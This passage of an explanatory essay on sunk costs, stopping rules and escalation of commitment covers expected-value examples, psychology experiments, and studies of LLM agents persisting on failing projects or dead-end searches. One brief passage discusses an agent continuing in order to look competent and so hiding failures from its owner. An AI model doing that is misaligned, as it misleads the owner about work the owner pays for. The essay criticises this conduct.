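Staging helps because it lets the agent stop when it succeeds and continue past its original limit if it hasn't. Suppose first that it can stop on success but still has a limit of 34.7 units. Its chance of success is still 75%. Each unit of effort has a 1 in 25 chance of success, so its average effort is 25 times its overall chance of success, or 18.75 units. Stopping early therefore raises the net value from 40.3 to 56.25. The agent reaches the limit without success a quarter of the time. If it can then continue, it faces the same task again, with a net value of 75, which adds 18.75 on average and brings the total to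 75.

An agent that sees results only at intervals gets part of this benefit. If it checks after every b units of work, it uses b/(1 − exp(−b/25)) units on average. Checking every 10 units gives a net value of 69.7, and checking every 25 gives 60.4. If each check uses 2 more units, checking roughly every 10 units is best, with a net value of about 64.

### When to stop if the task may be impossible

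Nothing in the running example ever gives the agent a reason to stop, because it is certain that the task is possible. Suppose instead that the chance is 0.8. If the task is possible, the chance of getting through e units without success is exp(−e/25), and if it is impossible, that chance is 1. By Bayes' rule, the agent's belief that the task is possible after e failed units is

q(e) = 0.8 × exp(−e/25) / (0.8 × exp(−e/25) + 0.2)

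A little more effort, Δ, now succeeds with probability q × Δ/25, so it adds 4qΔ to the expected prize. This exceeds its cost only while q is above 0.25. The belief q keeps falling as the agent fails, so later effort would be worth even less. The agent should therefore stop when q reaches 0.25.

To find when that happens, it is easier to work with odds. The odds that the task is possible start at 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and fall to 4 × exp(−e/25) after e failed units. A belief of 0.25 means odds of 1 to 3, so

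4 × exp(−e/25) = 1/3

which gives e = 25 ln 12, or about 62.1 units.

| Units spent without success | Belief that the task is possible | Expected prize from one more unit | Value of continuing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 80% | 3.2 | 42.6 |
| 25 | 60% | 2.4 | 19.5 |
| 50 | 35% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 62.1 | 25% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 75 | 17% | 0.7 | 0 |

Under this plan, the agent wins the prize 73.3% of the time and spends 30.8 units on average, for a net value of 42.6. The best up-front commitment is 29.1 units, which nets 25.9. Staging is still valuable, but an agent unable to stop would lose the benefit, because it would spend everything it had one time in five.

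Having a limit matters more than setting it exactly. An agent that gave up after 35 units would net 38.2, and one that held out until 100 would net 38.9. But misjudging the starting belief changes the limit a lot. An agent that starts with a 50% belief that the task is possible should stop after 27 units, while one that starts at 95% should continue to 101. The limit also depends on the agent's other options. If it finds another task that returns 2 per unit of effort, it should drop this one when its belief falls to 50%, after about 35 units.

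When the hazard is rising, as in the three-stage task, the agent has to compare its outside option with the best longer run of effort, not just with the next unit.

### Spending as a stand-in for something else

Besides information, McAfee and colleagues point to limited money, limited time and reputation as reasons to take past spending into account.

Suppose an agent has spent 20 of its 60 units on the task worth 50 and can't borrow. A new task worth 120 that needs 60 units would have been a better choice at the start, but the agent has only 40 left and should finish the old one. Time works similarly. McAfee and colleagues observe that someone with little time left has less opportunity to recover what they put into something new. Both choices depend on the money or time that remains. The agent still couldn't afford the new task if a thief had taken the 20 units, so the continuation rule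 already covers these constraints.

Concern for reputation can give the person deciding different interests from whoever is paying. In *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989) consider a manager who buys expensive equipment and soon learns of a different machine that would do the job more cheaply. Switching would save the firm money, but the manager refuses. They attribute such refusals to reputation and private information, since switching may seem to admit that the first choice was poor. Refusing can then be rational for the manager even though it costs the firm money.

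A reputation for never backing down can also deter rivals, as in the last section. In *Sunk Costs*, the philosopher Brian Weatherson (2004) compares this to winning a game of Chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. It can work, but a small change in circumstances makes it a very bad strategy.

Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, argue that past spending can make up for a poor memory. In their model, an investor estimates a project's value, pays to start it, and later learns the cost of finishing. An investor who remembers the estimate can ignore the starting cost and should finish whenever the project is worth more than the remaining cost. But if the investor has forgotten the estimate, the starting cost can serve as a clue to what it was.

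For example, suppose projects are worth either 40 or 100, with equal probability. They cost either 10 or 50 to start and usually 20 to finish. A sensible investor starts a project worth 40 only if starting it costs 10. Now the cost of finishing unexpectedly rises to 80. If the accounts show a starting cost of 50, the project must be worth 100 and the investor should finish it. If they show a starting cost of 10, the project is worth 70 on average and the investor should stop.

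High past costs can also be a reason to stop. If a company finds it expensive to drill wells in one place, it may also find it expensive to extract the oil. Baliga and Ely call reluctance to continue after high past costs the *pro-rata effect*. They call greater willingness to continue the *Concorde effect*, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding after they knew it would be unprofitable.

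Baliga and Ely tested the theory in an experiment where the costs of starting and finishing were unrelated. When participants could see all the figures, they showed the pro-rata effect, although the starting cost was irrelevant to their decision. When they had to remember the project's value, the effect reversed, and they were roughly 20 to 30% more likely to finish after a high starting cost than after a low one. The reversal supports the memory theory. The theory doesn't directly explain the mistake people made with full information, which Baliga and Ely suggest came from a habit learned elsewhere.

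A new executive who takes over a project without its original analysis is in the same position as the forgetful investor, and so is an AI agent that resumes a task with a record of its spending but not of its reasons. Past spending is a crude substitute for those reasons because it can reflect an early mistake as easily as a well-founded forecast. An agent that records its forecast and reasons before starting, as recommended earlier, has little need to infer them from its spending.

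### Using past spending to bind a later choice

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended the habit of honouring sunk costs as a tool for self-control. An article from the Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of a person who wants to go to a concert on Saturday but expects to feel lazy that day. If they know they honour sunk costs, they can buy the ticket on Friday to make it more likely that they will go. Showing the ticket to a friend who doubts they will go may also convince the friend.

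The habit of honoring sunk costs may also improve earlier decisions. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) attributes to Nozick the idea that people who know they will finish what they start are more careful about what they take on.

This defence applies only to people who know that they will later choose badly. Even then, Doody notes, the philosopher David Steele objected that Nozick had given a reason to have the habit, not a reason to go to the concert once Saturday arrives. In practice, someone with the habit will also feel the same pull to use the ticket whether they are being lazy or have just learned that the singer has lost her voice. As Marginal Revolution puts it, "we cannot discard this proclivity when we ought to". An agent that can set itself a budget and a stopping rule can guard against laziness and still respond to news, so it has less use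 for the habit than people do.

### Caring about the past for its own sake

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (not the author of the betting rule) offers a more ambitious defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He argues that past costs can matter even to someone who foresees every result of their choices and so learns nothing from those costs. People may reasonably want the sacrifices others made for a good cause not to have been in vain. If those others can no longer finish the work, someone else can *redeem* their efforts by finishing it. A person who cares about this might complete the project even if an alternative would have slightly better results.

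An economist could reply that this person is satisfying a preference rather than honouring a sunk cost. The article *Redeeming sunk costs* (2020) describes Kelly's dilemma for this reply. If "honouring sunk costs" means being more inclined to continue because of a past investment, doing so is sometimes rational. If the phrase excludes people who want to redeem past sacrifices, it no longer covers some of the best-known examples, such as the argument that the United States should stay in Vietnam because of the soldiers who had already died.

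Weatherson objects that Kelly needs a fuller account of which past actions are worth redeeming. The Boston Red Sox signed the baseball player Tony Clark for $5 million and kept playing him long after it was clear that he couldn't hit. Playing him every day did nothing to redeem the decision to sign him.

Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, suggests that a past investment is sunk only if nothing the person can do, now or later, will make a noticeable difference to its value for them. Suppose someone has paid $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket to see a better one on the same night. Going to the worse concert wouldn't make the $120 a better purchase, so that money is sunk. But a lawyer who has recovered from addiction and has two offers of equally worthwhile work may reasonably prefer the job helping young people with drug problems, because it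 would make something valuable of his own worst years.

Portmore's *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* argues that the value of achieving a goal depends partly on how much the person gave up for it, rather than how much effort they made. On this view, a laboratory's spending on computation would rarely affect that value much, since it seldom involves a personal sacrifice.

Redeeming past sacrifices is a dangerous reason to continue if its value grows with the sacrifice. Each failure then makes eventual success seem more valuable, so the more casualties a war has caused, the more lives it seems to justify risking. Kelly can agree that this would be terrible, but he would call it a mistake about what is valuable rather than a sunk-cost fallacy. To limit the influence of this motive, an agent should decide how much redemption is worth and add that amount to the value of finishing the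 task. If a task worth 35 needs 40 more units, the agent should finish it only if redeeming the earlier work is worth more than 5.

Doody's own defence is about how people appear to others and to themselves. In Doody's terms, a person suffers *diachronic misfortune* if their choices over time leave them worse off than different choices would have. Someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and stays at home has plainly suffered it, because they could have stayed at home and kept the money. If they go, they can still plausibly claim that they wanted to see the opera all along.

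Doody argues that people depend on being chosen as partners, so they have come to care deeply about seeming consistent and successful. Given that desire, it can be reasonable to go to the opera because one has already bought the ticket. The same desire explains why past spending influences people in some cases and not in others. Few people who have rented an expensive raincoat for a camping trip would feel any urge to wear it in bright sunshine, since everyone can see that the forecast was wrong and wearing the coat wouldn't hide that.

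Doody concedes that honouring sunk costs is irrational for someone who mainly wants to make as much money as possible. This applies to most of the commitments discussed here, because an agent working with someone else's budget should serve the owner's aims. An agent that continues in order to look competent also hides the failures that the owner most needs to hear about.

### The cost of changing plans

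A less controversial reason for sticking with a course of action is that changing it takes effort and disrupts other people. Sticking with a choice also gives people consistency and stability when they can't rank two options against each other. IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025) describes work by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie on such incomplete preferences. This second reason no longer applies if one option turns out to be clearly better.

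The philosopher Michael Bratman made plans central to his account of intention because people have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. An intention settles a question so that they can plan around the answer, which works only if they don't keep reopening the question. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday can book a hotel and arrange a meeting there, but not if they reconsider the trip every hour.

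Computer scientists adopted this idea in *belief-desire-intention* agents, programs that store their beliefs, goals and commitments separately. Research on these programs compares *bold* agents, which rarely reconsider their plans, with *cautious* agents, which reconsider often. Which type does better depends largely on how quickly the world changes.

Suppose a plan has ten steps that each take 1 unit of effort, and after every step there is some chance that the goal becomes worthless. A bold agent carries out all ten steps without checking. A cautious agent checks before every step except the first, using 0.2 units per check, and stops if the goal has become worthless. If the chance of that is 1% per step, the bold agent does better, because it wastes 0.4 units on average while the cautious agent uses 1.7 on checks. At 10%, the cautious agent does better, using an average of 1.2 units on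 checks when the bold agent wastes 3.5.

An agent whose plan fails partway through can do more than continue or stop. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) models an AI agent that can repair the plan, make a new one or abandon the goal, for example after an airline cancels a flight it has booked. Repair takes more resources, and gives a worse result, the more of the plan the damage affects. Making a new plan takes a fixed amount of resources and gives the best available result, but it changes more of what other people were relying on. The model gives each change a penalty, which Tewari calls the *stability price*.

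The best policy is to repair the plan if the damage is below a certain threshold. Above it, the agent should make a new plan, or abandon the goal if even a new plan is worth less than the outside option. In Tewari's baseline example, the plan has 30 steps, the goal is worth 40, and making a new plan reduces the payoff by 3. If nobody else relies on the plan, the agent should replace it once the damage affects about 32% of the steps. If each changed step causes other people a loss of 0.25, the threshold rises to about 65%.

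The damage also depends on how the steps are connected. If each of the 30 steps relies on the one before, the agent has to recheck 15.5 steps on average after a single failure at a random step, compared with only the failed step if the steps are independent.

Tewari did not fit the model to data, so the model's thresholds are illustrations, not recommended settings. The model's general pattern agrees with a 2026 test of travel-planning agents that Tewari cites, in which no strategy was always best. Repairing an itinerary kept 86 to 92% of its content, compared with 57 to 65% for making a new plan, but a new plan did better when several things had gone wrong and the agent's own model was good at planning.

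Tewari's agent would replan after every disturbance if making a new plan took no effort and nobody relied on the old one. When changing plans takes effort or disrupts others, the agent should sometimes keep following a plan that it would never choose if it were starting afresh. To an observer this may look like honouring a sunk cost, but the agent's reason is the effort and disruption that a change would still cause. Tewari adds that repeated repairs may make a plan increasingly awkward to run. Once that burden outweighs what another repair would save, the agent should discard the plan and make a new one, however much work went into the repairs.

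## Recognising and preventing escalation in people and organisations

Psychologists have tried to separate escalation from sensible persistence with experiments that vary how much people have already spent, or who decided to spend it, while keeping the prospects the same.

### Staw's investment task

Barry Staw began this line of research with *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He asked 240 business students to imagine managing the finances of a company with falling profits. Half chose whether the consumer products or industrial products division would get an extra $10 million, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. All of them then saw results for the next five years, in which either the chosen division had started to make a profit while the other kept losing money, or the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

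Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average. Each of the other three groups gave it between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw attributed the difference to *self-justification*, in which people responsible for a bad decision invest more in it because stopping would mean admitting that it was bad.

The task has no correct answer, since a struggling division might need the money more. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, explain that researchers therefore compare people who made the first decision with people who didn't. But these groups may also differ in their preferences. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who chose a division usually prefer it, whereas people who were told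 about someone else's choice may prefer either one. Suppose everyone gives $13 million to the division they prefer and $7 million to the other. Choosers who prefer the chosen division will give it $13 million, while the other group, if evenly split, will give it $10 million on average, even though nobody is trying to justify an earlier decision.

The result has also been hard to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's task into Polish and analysed answers from 365 people. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the replication didn't ask choosers to justify their decision in writing, as Staw had, and doing so may have strengthened their commitment. Singer and Singer (1986) had already found no escalation among people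 whose own choice had failed. Some cut its funding and others split the money about equally. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Responsibility may increase escalation in some settings, but this task doesn't show it reliably. That also matters for *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) and other work on escalation in language models.

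### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked for the sunk cost effect among people who had spent their own money. They sold season tickets for a university theatre at $15 (the normal price), $13 or $8, in random order, and then counted how many tickets 54 of the buyers used.

| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
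|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price attended more often than people who had received a discount, but the groups didn't differ significantly in the second half. This is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. If past spending drives attendance, a $7 discount should reduce it more than a $2 discount, but it didn't. The first-half difference is also significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided one.

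Arkes and Blumer found a much larger gap with their best-known question. They asked people to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said they would spend the last 10% of the funds to finish. When the company had spent nothing and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane, only 10 of 60 (17%) agreed.

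But for the same $1 million, the first group would get a finished $10 million plane and the second only a $1 million plane. Arkes and Blumer therefore tried a version in which the new plane would cost $10 million, and again 10 of 60 people agreed. In that version, however, people had to spend ten times as much as the group finishing a plane. A cleaner test would compare the first group with people who had inherited the 90% finished plane for nothing.

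Another of their questions has a simpler flaw. People imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 people, 33 chose the $100 trip. But when people had won a free choice between the trips and only learned their prices, 44 of 86 chose the $100 one. They had spent nothing, so a sunk cost can't explain their choice. Perhaps they took the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

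Recent experiments with real costs have found smaller effects. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) reports a preregistered study in which 1,806 people paid a randomly assigned price to enter a 14-minute task. Paying $2 more led people to play 1.1 minutes longer, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, someone who paid the higher price would outlast someone who paid the lower one only about 52.5% of the time.

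They also varied how long viewers of 11,328 YouTube videos had to watch an advertisement before they could skip it. Longer waits had no significant overall effect on engagement with the videos, partly because more people left before the video began. This kind of dropout can mislead anyone studying real projects. If a large upfront investment drives away people with little interest, those who remain will seem more committed even if the investment changed nobody's mind.

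Some people clearly err by keeping a worse option after working for it. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one, and 23% kept the worse ticket. The *endowment effect*, the tendency to value things more because one owns them, explained only about a third of this. The evidence for a sunk-cost effect is more doubtful for effort than for money. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) report that direct replications of a claimed sunk-cost effect for mental effort failed.

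### When the error is in the success curve

A person can escalate by using a bad rule, such as counting past spending as a reason to continue, or by using the right rule with the wrong success curve. In another version of the plane question, Arkes and Blumer asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially. People who had already spent the money said 41% on average, and people who hadn't said 34%. If success were worth 100 and finishing cost 38, someone comparing future benefits with future costs would go ahead under the first forecast but not the second.

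People may escalate because their forecast is too optimistic, or because they ignore the forecast once they have a sunk cost. A better forecast might correct the first error but not the second, which might instead call for teaching people to ignore sunk costs. Arkes and Hutzel (2000) tried to separate these errors in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*. In a scenario about investing in a plane, they told some people that a marketing department with a record of accurate forecasts put the plane's chance of success at 34%. Of these people, 70% of those with a sunk cost invested, compared with 29% of those without one. This gap of about 41 percentage points was close to the 45-point gap when they gave no forecast, so optimism wasn't necessary for the effect.

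In a second experiment, people gave higher estimates after deciding whether to continue (57% on average) than before (50%). Arkes and Hutzel conclude that optimism is a rationalisation of the decision rather than its cause. But people rationalising a decision to stop should lower their estimates, and the effect of timing did not differ significantly between those who continued and those who stopped.

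The same experiment is informative because participants had to estimate two points on the success curve, the chance of success with the remaining funds and the chance without them.

| Group | Chance without the funds | Chance with the funds | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chose to continue | 47% | 78% | 31 points |
| Chose to stop | 33% | 60% | 27 points |
| 90% of the money already spent | 51% | 68% | 17 points |
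| 10% of the money already spent | 29% | 69% | 40 points |

People who chose to continue were much more hopeful about the project in general, but only slightly more hopeful about what the extra money would achieve. The decision should depend on how much the money would raise the chance of success, so an organisation that asks managers only "How likely is this to succeed?" will learn little about whether to fund the project.

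The last two rows also cast doubt on an apparent case of escalation. More people wanted to finish the plane when 90% of the research money had been spent (58%) than when 10% had been spent (37%), although they thought the remaining funds, which were much smaller, would help less. By these estimates, finishing the plane after 90% had been spent was worthwhile if success was worth at least 59% of the original budget. After only 10% had been spent, success had to be worth at least 2.25 times the budget.

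People may also overestimate their influence. Arkes and Hutzel cite Ellen Langer's finding that people value a raffle ticket more when they have picked the number themselves, although this can't improve its chances. They also cite a survey of some 3,000 new business owners, a third of whom were completely certain they would succeed, and an owner with that belief will see each setback as only a delay.

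In three experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people responsible for a failed investment evaluated information in a way that favoured reinvesting, although they did not search for favourable information more than others did. This evaluation explained part of their extra spending. Giving a manager more reports is therefore unlikely to correct the manager's forecast if the same manager decides which reports to believe.

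### Telling the other explanations apart

*Loss aversion* is the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which includes loss aversion, each further loss also hurts less than the one before. Suppose a loss of x feels as bad as the square root of x, so a manager who has lost 36 feels 6 units of pain. A new gamble has a 20% chance of recovering everything and an 80% chance of losing another 13. The manager takes the gamble, even though it loses 3.2 on average, because it reduces the expected pain from 6 to 5.6. A total loss of 49 would feel only slightly worse than the current loss of 36.

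Arkes and Blumer thought the underlying motive was a dislike of seeming wasteful. They asked people to imagine having two identical frozen dinners, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and having to throw one away. Most had no preference, but 21 people would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 would eat the $3 one. Loss aversion and self-justification don't easily explain this choice, because it involved no gamble and no failing project to defend. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies of this motive and reproduced the results of two.

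Dislike of waste can also make people spend too little. In another question, a bankrupt competitor offered a printing company a far better press for $10,000. Of the people told that the company had just bought delivery trucks, 77% accepted the offer, compared with 53% of those told it had just bought a press. For the second group, buying another press would have made the earlier purchase look wasted.

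Experiments also give some support to the earlier explanation that the manager refused to switch machines because of career incentives. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants and concludes that people who escalate are both trusted and trustworthy.

The table lists a change that should reduce escalation if each explanation is right.

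| Explanation | Change that should reduce escalation |
|---|---|
| Self-justification | Someone else made the first decision |
| Loss aversion | The manager treats the loss as final and starts again from zero |
| Dislike of waste | The unfinished work has another use |
| Nearness to completion | The same spending has completed less of the project |
| Optimism about further effort | An independent forecaster supplies the success curve |
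| Career incentives | Stopping no longer harms the manager's reputation or pay |

These causes can occur together. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* interprets a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues as showing that escalation has many sources, including protecting one's image, conflicts of interest, and a lack of information or alternatives. Greater awareness of the sunk-cost fallacy would do little to address most of these.

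### Were the famous cases really mistakes?

The best-known examples of escalation are public projects, where incentives often explain it better than psychology does. In 1981, supporters of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway told the US Senate that stopping it would waste the money already invested. Arkes and Blumer quote two of them, Senators Denton of Alabama and Sasser of Tennessee, but acknowledge that they may have had other motives. Both states stood to benefit. The Senate voted to continue even after another senator pointed out that no coal company had expressed interest in using the waterway. That vote is easier to explain if supporters wanted the construction work than if they had misjudged demand.

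The essay similarly notes that political and legal obstacles kept Britain and France from withdrawing from Concorde. Any expense of breaking an agreement lies in the future, so it should count in the decision whether to withdraw.

Expo 86, a world's fair in Vancouver, is another standard example of escalation. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) lists benefits that its planners were counting on, including a stadium, a convention centre, a monorail and an estimated $491 million in revenue from the fair. A critic who looks only at the fair's rising costs will miss these benefits. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, presents a simulation in which managers keep recommitting resources, as in escalation, without making any decision errors.

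Option value can also justify persistence. IESE Business School gives the example of Apple's Lisa, a $10,000 computer that failed in 1983 but supplied windows, menus and icons for the Macintosh a year later. We should be careful with this example because people remember the Lisa because the Macintosh succeeded, just as they remember Concorde because it lost money. Neither outcome shows whether continuing was sensible given what managers knew at the time.

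### A test for a continuing project

An auditor should check the rule and the success curve separately. To check the rule, they can ask whether someone given the project today, as it stands, would pay to finish it. If the managers' case depends on what they have already spent, they should say what they learned from it about the remaining work. To check the curve, the auditor should ask the managers to estimate the remaining cost and the chance of success with and without more funds, then compare their earlier estimates with what happened.

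Suppose two teams have each spent 80 units on a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing otherwise. Both teams say they need another 30 units and have a 60% chance of success. The best alternative use of the money would net 5.

At its last review, Project A's team said that 50 units of work remained. The team has spent 20 since then and now says that 30 remain, so the work is going as forecast. Continuing nets 60 − 30 = 30 on average, so the auditor should approve it.

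Project B's team estimated that it needed 30 more units at each of its last three reviews, and it has spent 20 units after each one. Those 60 units have not reduced the estimate. If the true remaining cost is 60, continuing would only break even on average at the team's own 60% chance of success, and would lose an average of 20 if the chance is 40%. The auditor should stop this project unless a cheap test can quickly show that the work is nearly done.

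*Of Sinking and Escalating* (Gely, 1998) describes a case like Project B, modelled on the Shoreham nuclear plant in New York. The first estimate was about $70 million, and a new plan soon raised it to over $250 million. The company had spent more than $80 million before it had a construction permit, and after seven years costs exceeded $2.5 billion. At that point the auditor still has to estimate the remaining cost, but has very little reason to accept the company's figure.

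### Remedies that researchers have tested

General education seems to do little to prevent escalation. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, and about a third chose the more expensive trip, the same proportion as among psychology students who had never taken economics.

Planning in advance has worked better. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) asked people to form an if-then plan to think carefully when they reached a critical point. This made people less likely to stick to a failing course in three experiments, one with a standard escalation task and two based on poker. The plan committed them to a review rather than to quitting, so they could still respond to good news.

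A firmer safeguard is to publish a target in advance and stop if the project misses it. Simonson and Staw compared several remedies and reported that setting minimum targets in advance reduced commitment, as did judging managers on how they made a decision instead of on its outcome. The second finding is now doubtful because a later replication failed to reproduce the effects of accountability, even with a stronger treatment. The stopping point should come from the success curve. For the earlier task with an 80% chance of being possible, it was 62 units without success.

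Bringing in a new decision maker to prevent self-justification has had mixed results. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989) found that giving the second decision to someone else helped only under some conditions, and found no support for making failure less risky for the manager. A 2022 study of changing who is responsible also had mixed results, according to FORRT's record of replications of *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. A newcomer may adopt the old commitment. When Arkes and Blumer described the unfinished plane as another company's project, 64% of people still wanted to finish it, down from 85%. The newcomer should therefore get an independent forecast as well as the original reasons for the project.

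The wording of a review can also affect escalation. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) told some people that a failing project would end unless they acted to fund it, and told others that it would continue unless they acted to stop it. The first group was more willing to continue, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over four experiments, apparently because bad news makes people want to do something. A review should therefore present stopping as an action too, such as moving the staff to a named alternative. Automatic expiry may still be useful in organisations where nobody would otherwise hold a review, a situation these experiments did not test.

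Managers may also find ways around a rule. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* mentions a bank whose loan officers evaded a policy meant to stop them from standing by bad loans, although the policy seems to have helped overall. A strict rule can also end good projects. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted too long affects later escalation differently from having quit too early. To find out whether its limits are ending good projects, an organisation can occasionally let a project run past them, just as an agent can test its forecasts by sometimes spending more than they justify.

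## Testing whether AI agents stop when they should, and making them stop

An operator who wants an AI agent to abandon hopeless work can tell it when to stop or build a limit into the software that runs it. The operator needs the limit only if the agent would otherwise carry on too long. Researchers have tested whether agents do, using both written scenarios about failing projects and agents whose own work was going badly. The models generally did better in the written scenarios.

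### Failing projects on paper

Models that decide alone have generally shown little escalation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases using business scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation of commitment and 0.60 for anchoring, the tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number.

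*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* describes a closer test, in which o4-mini, a 2025 model from OpenAI, was given Staw's investment task. When the model had chosen a division itself and the division had then done badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million. When a predecessor had made the choice, it gave $5.18 million. Staw's students had done the opposite, giving more when the choice had been their own. The result shows that o4-mini wasn't justifying its earlier choice, but it doesn't show that the model invested well, because the task has no correct answer.

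In another version, o4-mini advised a vice-president on how to invest the $20 million. In 500 trials after bad results, it never backed a plan to reinvest in the same division. But it backed reinvestment in only 5.6% of trials when the division was doing well, so we can't attribute its refusals to good judgment about failure.

Pairs of o4-mini models, which exchanged three rounds of messages before investing, escalated far more. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one model decided and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they decided as equals. A second copy of a model is therefore a doubtful safeguard, at least if the two have to agree.

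The last experiment used a much more loaded prompt. It cast o4-mini as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over two decades. The executive's stock options depended on the division, their job was at risk, and they were going through a divorce while paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. This result is hard to interpret because the prompt supplies the pressure that the experiment is meant to study. An executive with those stock options has a selfish reason to fund the division, so the model may have just played the role well. The experiment shows that a prompt can make o4-mini escalate, but not how often it would do so in ordinary work.

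Another problem is that models may act out what they have read, since their training data describes the classic experiments and their results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) tested for this by naming the experiment in some prompts but not others, and by replacing textbook scenarios with invented ones. One model, gpt-oss-120B, never followed a group's obviously wrong answer when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When told it was taking part in a famous conformity experiment, it followed the group 83.3% of the time, yet it showed no sunk-cost effect.

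Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, found a subtler effect in Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They gave it Arkes and Blumer's question about the unfinished plane, along with an edited version. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest. But when the company had already spent money, the probability Jev gave to investing rose from 1% to 6–7% in the original question, and from zero to about 9% in the edited one.

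This matters for a program that ranks projects by their probabilities, or acts whenever a probability passes a threshold, but someone who reads only Jev's answer can ignore it. Still, the rise in the original question may not be an error, since the two companies would get different planes for their money.

Jev also answered a well-known probability puzzle correctly in all 500 responses, but got an adapted version wrong in all 500. Familiar questions can therefore make a model look more capable than it is. Similarly, a model that gives the textbook answer about someone else's plane may behave differently when the failing project is its own.

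### Stuck on a dead end

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied agents that were partway through a search. They invented small collections of documents about fictional people and organisations, so the agents couldn't answer from memory. In one example, the agent must find the organisation founded by the curator of an event. One trail of documents leads from the event to its curator and then to the answer, while another leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company.

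Xiao and Yu inserted ten finished steps into the agent's history before it began. In the dead-end version, all ten followed the wrong trail. In the neutral version, the steps had the same format and nearly the same length but consisted of looking through irrelevant documents. The agent could then make 12 tool calls, not counting the inserted steps. Xiao and Yu recorded a switch if at least one of the agent's own searches returned mostly documents from the right trail.

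| Model | Switched after neutral history | Switched after dead-end history |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Eight of the nine models switched less often after a dead end than after a neutral history, by 3.6 to 63.5 percentage points. The two histories were equally long, so length can't explain the difference. For most models, the effect was modest and the great majority of runs still found the right trail.

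To test for self-justification, Xiao and Yu gave agents a summary of the dead-end work and described it either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models switched, and for eight models the data ruled out an effect larger than five points in either direction. Qwen3-Next, the model most affected by dead ends, switched 8 points less often when the work was described as someone else's. This is the opposite of what self-justification would predict, but the difference could be chance.

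So fixation seems to explain the agents' behavior better than self-justification does. The dead end probably fills the agent's context with names and phrases that shape its next search, no matter who wrote them. The ownership test doesn't completely rule out self-justification, because it used short summaries while the main test used full records of tool calls. But o4-mini's investments also point against self-justification. If fixation is the problem, giving a new agent the task along with the old agent's notes will probably help little. Giving it only the question, and perhaps a short list of what the old agent ruled out, seems more promising, though Xiao and Yu didn't test this.

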